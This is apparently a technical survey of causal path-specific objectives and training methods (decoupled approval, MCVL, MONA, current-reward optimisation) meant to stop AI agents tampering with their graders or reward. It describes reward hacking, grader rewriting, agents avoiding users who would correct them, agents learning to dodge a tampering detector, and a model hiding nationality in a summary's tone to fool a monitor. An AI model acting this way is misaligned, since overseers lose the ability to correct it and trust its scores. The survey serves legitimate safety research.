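Richens and colleagues allow defaults other than inaction. They would compare a drug with a placebo, and a negligent doctor with standard clinical policy. They also have a path-specific measure of harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost them either way, so the overall harm is zero. To find the harm Alice did directly, Richens and colleagues cut the path through Eve and hold Eve at what she actually did, which was nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then have kept his clubs.

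The severed variable here takes its actual value, whereas Farquhar and colleagues give it the default one. The actual value is convenient for assessing an act after the event, because one can look it up, but it would be a poor choice for training. If the gain through the code is measured with the grader as the agent left it, rewriting the grader to give 10 to everything gains nothing, since the old code would get 10 too. But an agent that fixes the code and also makes the grader multiply every score by 100 gains $100 \times (7 - 2) = 500$, so it has an incentive to alter the grader. With the intact grader as the baseline, the same action gains 5.

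Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this definition nobody can do harm by taking the default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. This surely harms the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues would change the default to "no treatment" for that question, which gives the intuitive answer but requires already knowing which answer one wants. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of utility that isn't tied to any action, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about what it should be.

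A similar objection applies to training. The default policy's effect relative to itself is zero by construction, so the method can't show whether the default is manipulative, and someone has to establish that separately.

### What could justify a baseline

One standard is accuracy, which the designer can check after training by comparing the forecast with how the delicate state behaves. In the grader example, the working default gives version 2 a probability of 0.8, which matches how often it arrives when the agent submits careful code. The idle default gives it a probability of 0 and is wrong four times out of five. A large gap between forecast and behavior means that the forecast is poor or that the agent is influencing the delicate state by accident.

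An accurate forecast isn't enough, though. If an agent persuades the reviewers every time and bases its forecast on its own policy, it correctly predicts version 1 because it makes version 1 happen. So the default policy must also leave the delicate state to the people or processes that ought to determine it. In the discussion of the post on baselines, Krakovna says that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. That distinction may be workable for a penalty on side effects, but it is harder to maintain when the default marks what someone is answerable for. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, a passer-by who doesn't give Bob any golf clubs does him no harm, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs Bob has paid for does, because we expect a clerk to hand them over.

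For a grader, a forecast can usually be both accurate and fair. The reviewers are entitled to change the grader and the agent isn't, so the forecast can use a default policy of submitting honest work without lobbying anyone. A recommender has no such default, since every selection of articles, even a random one, influences its readers somehow. Carroll and colleagues found that the influence in an example like Bob's came to seem desirable when they told a different story about the same equations. A designer therefore can't determine from the causal model alone which version of Bob to use in the forecast.

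## When path-specific effects can be measured

After a forecast gives the severed variable a value, the designer must find out what reward an action would earn if the variable had that value. For a coding agent's single action, a saved copy of the grader is enough. But when the agent acts more than once and chance affects what happens, even unlimited experiments may not determine that reward.

### The condition for experiments to succeed

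Suppose an experimenter can set any variables in a causal graph, repeat each experiment as often as necessary, and record everything that follows. An effect is identifiable if any two causal models that share the graph and agree on all these experiments also agree on the effect. Avin and colleagues found exactly when this fails for path-specific effects. Call a path blocked if it contains a severed arrow, and open otherwise. In a graph without hidden common causes, experiments fail to determine the effect of an action on an outcome exactly when some variable $W$ between them has

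- an open path leading to it from the action,
- an open path leading from it to the outcome, and
- a blocked path leading from it to the outcome.

$W$ is the recanting witness. It has to respond to the new action along one route and to the default action along another, like a witness who changes his story. If the graph does have hidden common causes, such a variable still rules out identification, but its absence no longer guarantees success. (In Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, a stray "no" reverses the meaning.)

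In the AZT example, pneumonia is the witness for the effect that leaves out antibiotics. But experiments can determine the effect that leaves out painkillers. Because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, a designer can move the cut back to the arrow from AZT to headaches without changing the effect. In general, an effect is identifiable when one can move every cut back in this way to an arrow that leaves the action.

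The coding agent's single action passes this test, because the designer cuts only the arrow from the action to the grader. Even if the outcomes were random, experiments could supply everything in the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}] = \sum_{s,z} \mathbb{E}[R_{s,z}]\; P(S_a = s)\; P(Z_{\bar a} = z).$$

The experimenter records the code that the action $a$ produces and the grader that the default action $\bar a$ leaves behind, then scores each version of the code with each version of the grader.

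### Why agents that act repeatedly fail the test

Suppose the agent acts twice. Its first action changes a configuration file, which is part of the robust state $S_1$. The program reads this file when it runs, a route to the reward that the designer permits. The next build also uses the file to assemble the grader $Z_2$, and the designer severs that route. The file is therefore a recanting witness, because computing the effect requires running the program with the agent's version while building the grader from the default one. For this reason, experiments can identify the effects that Farquhar and colleagues train on only over a single time step.

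Isolating the grader from the file isn't enough, because the agent looks at $S_1$ before it chooses its second action, and that action may alter the grader. The path $A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to Z_2 \to R$ contains a severed arrow, so $S_1$ is still a witness. $S_1$ stops being a witness only if later actions can't affect the grader either.

The designer could instead cut only the arrow from the present action to the grader. Every cut arrow then starts at the action, so the effect is identifiable, but the route through the configuration file is open again.

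Measuring direct tampering is easier. An auditor might want to know how much an agent gains by editing the grader directly while the configuration file stays at its default value for all purposes. The file then has only one value, so it causes no contradiction. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions under which data determine an effect of this kind when researchers can observe the witness. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy variables to estimate such an effect when there are also hidden common causes.

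### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows why the witness is a problem. Let $S$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, whether the agent takes the default action or a new one. $Z$ copies $S$, and the reward $R$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The designer severs the arrow from $S$ to $Z$, so $Z$ takes the value it would have had under the default action.

The missing fact is how the coin would have landed in the same run under the other action. In one model $S$ is the same under both actions, while in the other the new action always turns the coin over.

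| Model | $S$ under the default action | $Z$ imposed | $S$ under the new action | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite side | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The default action always gives a reward of 0, so the path-specific effect of the new action is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

Every experiment gives the same data in both cases. Under either action, the experimenter sees that the coin $S$ is fair, $Z$ matches it and the reward is 0. If she sets $S$, $Z$ copies it and the reward is still 0. If she sets $Z$, the coin is still fair, so the reward is 1 half the time. If she sets both, she determines the reward. More data won't help, because each run has only one action and the effect depends on what $S$ would be under two actions in the same run. If the new action turned the coin over in 30% of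 runs, the effect would be 0.3, and the data would still be the same.

Avin and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of models. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, but the probability of the outcome under the path-specific intervention is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

The problem disappears if each action always produces a fixed value of $S$, because the experimenter can try both actions and compare. It also disappears when $S$ is random, provided $S$ and $Z$ contribute to the reward separately. With $R = S + Z$, only the average of $S$ under each action matters, and experiments can measure that. The coin's reward is instead $S + Z - 2SZ$, and the last term makes the effect depend on how often the values $S$ would take under the two actions agree.

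### Simulators and assumptions

There are several ways round this obstacle, and they give different answers for the coin.

| Method | Effect in the coin example | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that reuses its random numbers | 0 or 1, depending on the program | Assurance that the answer holds outside the simulator |
| Noise monotonicity | 0 | Any way to test the assumption |
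| Independence of $S$ under the two actions | 1/2 | Any way to test the assumption |
| Bounds | Between 0 and 1 | A single answer |
| Effects defined with fresh random draws | 0 | The comparison within a single run |

In a simulator, the designer can run the same case twice, which is impossible in the real world. She takes the default action, records $Z$, returns to the starting point, and takes the new action with the same random numbers and the recorded $Z$. The result is exact for that simulator. However, one programmer might code the coin to land the same way under both actions, and another might code it to land the opposite way under the new action. Both simulators would match all the experimental data.

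This is a smaller worry for coding agents, because the sandbox they train in is the real environment, not a model of it. A designer who can restore the sandbox to an earlier state and control its randomness can run both actions from the same point. Reusing a random seed isn't always enough, because if the new action makes a program draw one extra random number, the program will use different numbers from then on.

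Without a simulator, a researcher can start from the record of a real run. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to infer the noise values that could have produced the record and then apply a different action with the noise held at those values. This requires a causal model, and *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) points out that many causal models can fit the same decision process but imply different counterfactuals.

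Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, choose among these models with an assumption called noise monotonicity. They study how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. For example, an AI system might recommend a sepsis treatment that a clinician can override, and a different recommendation might help the patient only because the clinician reacts to it differently. They prove that data cannot determine such effects more than one step ahead, again because of a recanting witness.

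Noise monotonicity is the assumption that, for a chosen order of each variable's possible values, more noise never moves the variable down that order, whatever values its causes take. For the coin, this means that the same noise gives the same side under both actions, so the effect is 0. The assumption is enough to determine the effects that Triantafyllou and colleagues study. But they show that any such decision process has a monotonic model for any order of the values, so observing the process can never refute the assumption. In their test with six simulated agents, where they knew the true causal model, assuming the wrong order sometimes led to large errors.

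Another option is to assume that the value of $S$ under one action is independent of its value under the other. The two values then differ half the time, so the effect is 1/2. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show how a similar assumption can fail without experiments detecting it. In their example, researchers enrol some people in a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and observe others who can buy the drug in local shops. Trial participants receive the drug or a placebo at random, and have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect.

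Some people are keener on medical treatment than others. Outside the trial, keen people are more likely to buy ivermectin, but they have no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, they are more likely to accept the clinic's treatment, but the trial assigns ivermectin at random. Keenness therefore doesn't affect both ivermectin use and, by a separate route, eyesight in either group. But the natural direct effect of enrolment combines the ivermectin people would have taken outside the trial with the clinic treatment they would have had inside it. Keenness affects both, so the independence assumption is false, although neither group on its own shows any sign of a common cause.

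A cautious designer can avoid such an assumption and instead compute the range of effects that the data allow. Robins and colleagues give bounds of this kind for the natural direct effect, and *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for bounds on what the next state would have been after a different action. For a fair coin, the range is 0 to 1, which is useless. But if $S$ were 1 in 95% of runs under either action, its values under the two actions could differ in at most 10% of runs, and the effect would lie between 0 and 0.1. Bounds are therefore most useful when chance plays a small part. They may still fail to rank two actions, because the ranges for those actions can overlap.

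Even a wrong estimate removes the incentive to tamper if the imposed value of $Z$ doesn't depend on the action. However, the error can lead the trainer to reward the wrong action among those that remain.

### Effects that experiments can determine

Some statisticians, including Robins and colleagues, instead define direct and indirect effects by splitting the treatment into components that each act through a different route. The effect along one route is then the result of giving people one component without the other, as with the nicotine patch. The advantage of this "interventionist" account is that a future trial could test it. A coding agent's action may split in the same way into edits to the program and edits to the grader, so that a developer can apply the program edits and discard the grader edits.

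Splitting the action doesn't help with a recanting witness. Even if the developer separates the agent's edits, the program and the grader still depend on the same configuration file. Robins and colleagues prove that their account and the one based on nested counterfactuals are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness. Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, therefore also consider splitting the witness. For the coding agent, this would mean keeping two copies of the configuration file, one for the program and one for the build. This approach is less general because not every variable can be split. For example, a reader can't be given one set of opinions for choosing articles and another for everything else.

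An information-transfer intervention leaves a variable alone and changes only the information its effects receive from it, so it doesn't require physical components. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) compares this to studies in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. The names change the employer's information about the applicant's race, but not the race itself.

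*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) uses the same idea to define the effect of sending a new value along one path. The definition adds a second copy of the variables, with noise independent of the first copy's. A witness can then have one value in each copy without contradiction, and the distribution of the outcome is always identifiable. For the coin, $S$ comes from one toss and $Z$ from another, so they differ half the time under either action. Changing the action therefore has no effect, whichever of the two models is true.

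Vo and colleagues call the replacement value, which stands in for the witness on one of the routes, a "recanting twin". It is drawn at random from the values the witness takes among similar people. Earlier methods drew the mediator at random instead, and could give a nonzero effect through the mediator even when the mediator carried no effect for anybody. Díaz proved that his measure of a path's effect is zero if the path carries no effect for any individual. He describes his measures as showing how causes operate, not as advice about what to do.

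The reverse doesn't hold. In the coin example, if the new action turns the coin over, the original path-specific effect is 1 in every run, but the redefined effect is 0. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, measured how often the two definitions disagree by simulating 320 combinations of settings, in which a treatment could help some people and harm others along the same path. The definitions disagreed about whether a path's average effect was positive or negative in 5% to 43% of combinations, depending on the scenario, and ranked the four paths differently in roughly 15% to 60%.

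The definitions disagreed more often when a high value of the witness under one treatment tended to go with a low value under the other. Researchers can't learn from any experiment how these two values are related, so they can't check whether they are in a case where disagreement is more common. Le and colleagues chose their settings without a real application in mind, and in one scenario most of the differences in sign involved effects less than 0.05 apart. They also proved that the definitions coincide when the witness and the mediator contribute to the outcome separately, as in the version of the coin example with $R = S + Z$.

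Farquhar and colleagues' forecasts resemble these redefined effects more than their formal definition does. They draw the delicate state from its distribution given the present state, not from a rerun with the same noise. In the coin example, the default action and the new one would then both score 1/2, so the trainer would be indifferent between them. This score is identifiable, but it comes partly from combinations of $Z$ and $S$ that never occur, since in every real run $Z$ matches $S$ and the reward is 0.

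### When a learned model never sees the right case

Such combinations are harder to handle if the designer must learn the simulator from data. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection to an earlier proposal by Carey and colleagues that a content recommender should predict what users would click on if their opinions hadn't changed. Armstrong and Gorman tested the idea on a game, based on a patent, that chooses opponents for its players. A new player loses to an expert who has an expensive weapon, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

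The designers want to sell weapons, but not by misleading players about how good the weapons are. So they have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons were the same as before the match. In the first version of the example, the expert uses either a plain longsword or a showy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same skills from either match. Using the player's original opinion, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword either way, so it gains nothing by having the expert use the showy one.

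In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace, again no better than the longsword. A player who loses to a mace also learns something about how to fight with one.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's opinion of the mace | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword-fighting | As good as the longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace-fighting | Better than the longsword | Mace |
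| Mace | Mace-fighting | As good as the longsword (imposed) | Never observed |

The system needs the last row to score the choice of a mace-wielding opponent, but its data contain only the first two. Two models fit those rows equally well. The one in which opinions determine purchases predicts a longsword in the third row, and the one in which skills determine purchases predicts a mace. A system that learns the second model will keep matching new players with mace-wielders even though the designers have removed the influence through opinion, because it now predicts purchases from skill.

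More varied data might include a few real cases like the third row, but Armstrong and Gorman doubt that these would be typical. For example, an artist might never have noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

No variable in this graph is a recanting witness. The choice of opponent affects skill and opinion separately, and both affect purchases, so experiments could determine the effect, but nobody has run the right one. The designers could, for example, match some players against opponents who use a mace and then convince those players that the two weapons are equally good. The corresponding experiment is easy in a coding sandbox because the trainer can run any program against the original grader. But a trainer who used a learned model to predict scores could lack the right data,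 as the game's designers do. If every agent in the logs that altered the grader also added a certain file to the project, the model might predict a high score from the file even when the grader is set to the original.

Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the original proposal, agreed in the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives* that an agent without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable is statistically related to its utility. His group had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because such an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties".

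Everitt is right about the definition, because the system gains nothing from changing players' opinions in the model it has learned. But the definition takes that model as given, and the system still treats the players as it did before. Armstrong and Gorman's objection is therefore strongest against a designer who removes an arrow from the diagram and assumes that a learned predictor will exclude that effect too.

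Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs for agents that act repeatedly, defended the construction with another example. A recommender shows five posts in sequence, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes fond of pandas and will click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the system predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, it expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and chooses cats.

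This works because the system knows the user's original opinions. Holtman warned that a real recommender would struggle to learn them from a history of clicks that its own posts had influenced. Carey and colleagues had suggested training the predictor on data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman thought this could work but would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

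Holtman also changed the graph of the game. Armstrong and Gorman had assumed that the opponent affects purchases only through skill and opinion. Holtman added a direct arrow from opponent to purchases, because an opponent who steals all of a player's possessions also causes purchases, and he made the link between skill and opinion explicit. The designers can then impose the original value of skill as well as opinion, which stops the system from using skill as a substitute for opinion. The system might still use some other variable, and the designers could cut that path too, but each cut makes the system less able to sell weapons, which is its purpose. Holtman remarked that anyone who wanted to go far in this direction could more easily choose the opponents at random.

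## Training methods that cut a path to reward

A trainer who can't compute a full path-specific effect may still be able to cut one path and replace it with something they can obtain, such as today's reward function or a supervisor's opinion of an action. Several training methods do this, including some that Farquhar and colleagues argue are earlier special cases of their path-specific objectives.

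### Planning with today's reward function

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent tampers by changing the settings $\Theta$ that determine what each object is worth. An ordinary agent at step $k$ gains from this because it maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, which scores each future state with the settings in force at that time. What Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation uses the present settings throughout:

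$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

One method cuts the arrow from future settings to reward and replaces those settings with $\Theta_k$, which the agent can't alter because it comes before the agent's action. The idea has been traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

The agent may still care about future settings, because they determine how it will behave later. In the example of the grader due for an upgrade, fast code scores better on version 1 and careful code scores better on version 2. An agent that plans with version 1 wants to write fast code in every future task. It can foresee that the upgrade would make it switch to careful code, which scores 6 under version 1, while fast code scores 8. It therefore has a reason to block the upgrade, even though version 2 is not part of its objective.

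Everitt and colleagues call an agent that takes this into account "TI-considering" (TI stands for time inconsistency). In their grid, such an agent avoids the user who would correct its settings and keeps gathering rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would control all its later actions and never see the new settings. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so the user corrects them and the agent gathers diamonds.

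Whether it is better for an agent to consider or ignore time inconsistency (TI) depends on the threat. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes by its developers. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if nobody chooses deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best actions would follow it, may ignore the inconsistency, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take it into account.

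Even the TI-ignoring design assumes a graph in which the reward function is "private", meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, and scores states of the world rather than later reward functions. If other parties can read the agent's reward function, for instance, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Reward functions that the agent can't steer

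A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't plan for them. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that anticipate what their users will want. These agents treat the reward function as the output of a learning process, and the designer must ensure that the expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg call such a process "uninfluenceable" in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020).

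One way to build it is counterfactual reward. The designer picks a safe policy that nobody has optimised for reward. The agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state that its actions produce and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that the users would have installed if the agent had followed the safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this would have led to settings that reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds and gains nothing by changing the actual settings.

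The other way is direct learning. The reward depends on the intended settings $\Theta_*$, which are fixed but unknown, and the agent treats everything its users tell it as evidence about $\Theta_*$. It can't tamper with $\Theta_*$, because nothing it does affects what the designer had in mind. But its conclusions are very sensitive to its prior beliefs and to its model of how users' statements relate to their intentions. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it can't learn that model from data, and the designer has to supply it.

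Both designs leave the agent with a reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. They report that Armstrong and colleagues proved a similarly limited result: an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process won't deliberately steer which reward function it infers, but it may still speed up the learning by undesirable means. Either design can also lead the agent to disregard a genuine correction. A counterfactual agent disregards any correction the user would not have made under the safe policy.

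None of these methods protects the information that the reward function receives. An agent that plans with today's settings still gains reward by covering its camera with fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to address this by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An agent that knows the diamonds are fake then gets no reward for them.

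### A practical descendant

All this is theory about optimal agents. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging the future by an agent's current standards into a working algorithm, MCVL. It works with learners that store their experiences and train on random samples from the store. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL controls which experiences go into the store.

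When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's own reward model predicted, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. MCVL then runs both in a simulator and scores them with the agent's present estimates, held frozen:

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat V_n.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the agent's reward model predicts for step $t$, $\hat V_n$ is the agent's estimate of all the reward from step $n$ onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards that experience without replacing it and restarts the episode. This cuts the path from a corrupted reward, through the training data, to the agent's later behaviour.

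The agent's initial data must contain no hacking, because otherwise its current standards would be useless. For four grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in versions where the hack was impossible. For three simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the hack. The table lists the seven environments and the results of a simpler method, which freezes the reward model after this initial training, trains the agent on the model's predictions and admits every experience.

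| Environment | Source of false reward | Frozen reward model, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile pays +5, but exploiting it moves the box the wrong way | Matches ideal agent |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | True performance collapses |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato | Observed reward rises, true performance falls |
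| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | Matches ideal agent |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Keeping the arm in one small region for 15 frames pays +50 | Matches ideal agent |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed make a sensor add a bonus | Matches on average, one run in ten collapses |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front tip low adds a bonus | Matches ideal agent |

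Averaged over ten runs, MCVL performed about as well in all seven tasks as an ideal agent trained on the true reward, while the same learners without MCVL hacked the reward. But the frozen reward model did as well in five, so the old idea of keeping an earlier reward function was enough for most of these tasks. The checks were clearly worth adding in Absent Supervisor. The comparison in Tomato Watering is unfair because MCVL had a simulator that the bucket didn't affect, while the simpler method didn't use one. MCVL's need for this simulator fits Everitt and colleagues' point that protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs.

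On the three robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without the checks. MCVL is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, provided the frozen score is always within $\varepsilon$ of that return. If the reward model has already learned to reward the wrong behavior, as it might in a boat-racing game that gives points for collecting boosts, MCVL doesn't stop the agent from collecting them.

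MCVL filters experiences by how they would change the agent's behaviour, regardless of the path the reward took. In one version of Box Moving, the spurious +5 came from a tile at the top, where it didn't interfere with moving the box upwards, and MCVL admitted every experience in that version. A designer who had marked that tile as part of the delicate state would have excluded the 5 points.

### Asking about a different action

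The methods so far change the reward function or filter its output. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes decoupled approval, a method that instead changes which action the feedback is about.

The supervisor gives approval, a judgement of how good an action is in a given state with all its later consequences taken into account. Since approval already covers the future, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. In ordinary training it gets feedback on the action it has just taken, which may have corrupted the feedback channel in the meantime. In decoupled approval it draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. The update is

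$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the state $s'$ that the executed action $a$ leads to. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the corruption's average contribution to the update is

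$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)] = 0.$$

The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of the actions must add up to one. The agent therefore learns, on average, exactly what it would have learned from honest feedback.

Suppose, for example, that a supervisor's approval of a coding agent is 5 for fixing the code and 0 for rewriting the grader, but carrying out the rewrite adds 8 to whatever approval the system reports. In ordinary training, the fix gets 5 and the rewrite gets 8. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval, its policy chooses the rewrite with probability $p$, and the trainer repairs the channel after each step. Questions about the fix then get $5 + 8p$ on average and questions about the rewrite get $8p$, so the fix is ahead by 5 for any value of $p$.

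The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback on every action. If the rewritten grader reports 10 whatever the question, the fix gets $5(1-p) + 10p$ and the rewrite gets $10p$. The fix's lead shrinks to $5(1-p)$, and disappears if the agent always rewrites. The danger comes from what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only the feedback about themselves. If the rewrite adds 8 only to questions about rewriting, the fix gets 5 and the rewrite gets $8p$, so training favours the rewrite once $p$ is above 5/8. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method still works if the agent seldom takes such actions, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

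Uesato and colleagues tested it in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The system stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks or pick them up. An episode counts as tampering if the stored value ever differs from the true one by more than 10. They used two learning algorithms, policy gradients (the update above) and Q-learning.

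| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector sees tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on rewards that no block can corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

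The last row gives the rate of accidental tampering, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reaches the same rate, 6%. However, most of the drop from 78% came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained on plain approval didn't seek out the blocks, but tampered with any that lay on their way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit of approval alone will vary from task to task, because a single high-level action could set off a long series of tampering steps.

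Training that penalises the tampering a monitor recognises can teach an agent to tamper in ways the monitor misses. The detector had reliably caught an earlier tampering agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without stopping the episode 46% of the time.

The agents in the experiment received unusually good approval because Uesato and colleagues got it from a network they had trained on the true rewards, not from people. They ran most agents for roughly 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much sooner. People could hardly judge that many actions. They would also have to evaluate actions whose results they never see, since the agent asks about one action and carries out another.

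### Cutting every path through the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval for a different purpose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it targets reward hacks that need several steps, in which an early action sets up a later one. An ordinary agent picks an action for its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards. A MONA agent maximises only

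$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The method cuts every path from an action through later states to later rewards, and the overseer's foresight takes their place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram that the agent has no control incentive over any later state or reward. It still has one over the approval itself, so it may try to make a plan look better to the overseer than it is.

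The tests of MONA compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback. The only difference is whether rewards from later steps count towards earlier actions. In two of the tests, the agent is Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the coding task, the model first writes ten test cases for a problem and gets a score for their validity and correctness. It then writes a program and gets a score for passing its own tests. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. On average over ten runs of each method, it earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

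The other language task concerns loan applications. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow does so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the same change hardly affected its score.

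The third test is a small grid with a camera, where the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera, but agents that looked only one step ahead never did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

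The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its result served as approval for the summary. Nationality influenced the decisions again, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues consider this variant conceptually related to decoupled approval. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happened when someone carried it out.

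MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding test, a model could still hard-code the expected outputs when it writes the program. Systems that train coding agents on a single pass-or-fail result treat a whole attempt as one step, so a trainer using MONA would have to divide the attempt into parts that an overseer can judge separately. An agent that rewrites the grader and gets its score within the same part would still be rewarded for doing so.

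MONA also limits an agent's ability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025, and meant MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

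### Separating evidence from pressure

The same causal idea can apply to what influences a model's answers, even when no reward is involved. Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong. Training them simply to stand firm doesn't solve this, because they should still change their answers when given good evidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, treat evidence as a permitted influence on the model's answer and pressure from the user as a forbidden one.

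In the main test, a model estimates a hidden fact from clues with stated reliability, and then the user disagrees. The disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it doesn't. The correct degree of belief follows from the laws of probability. Under pressure, the model Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77% of the time.

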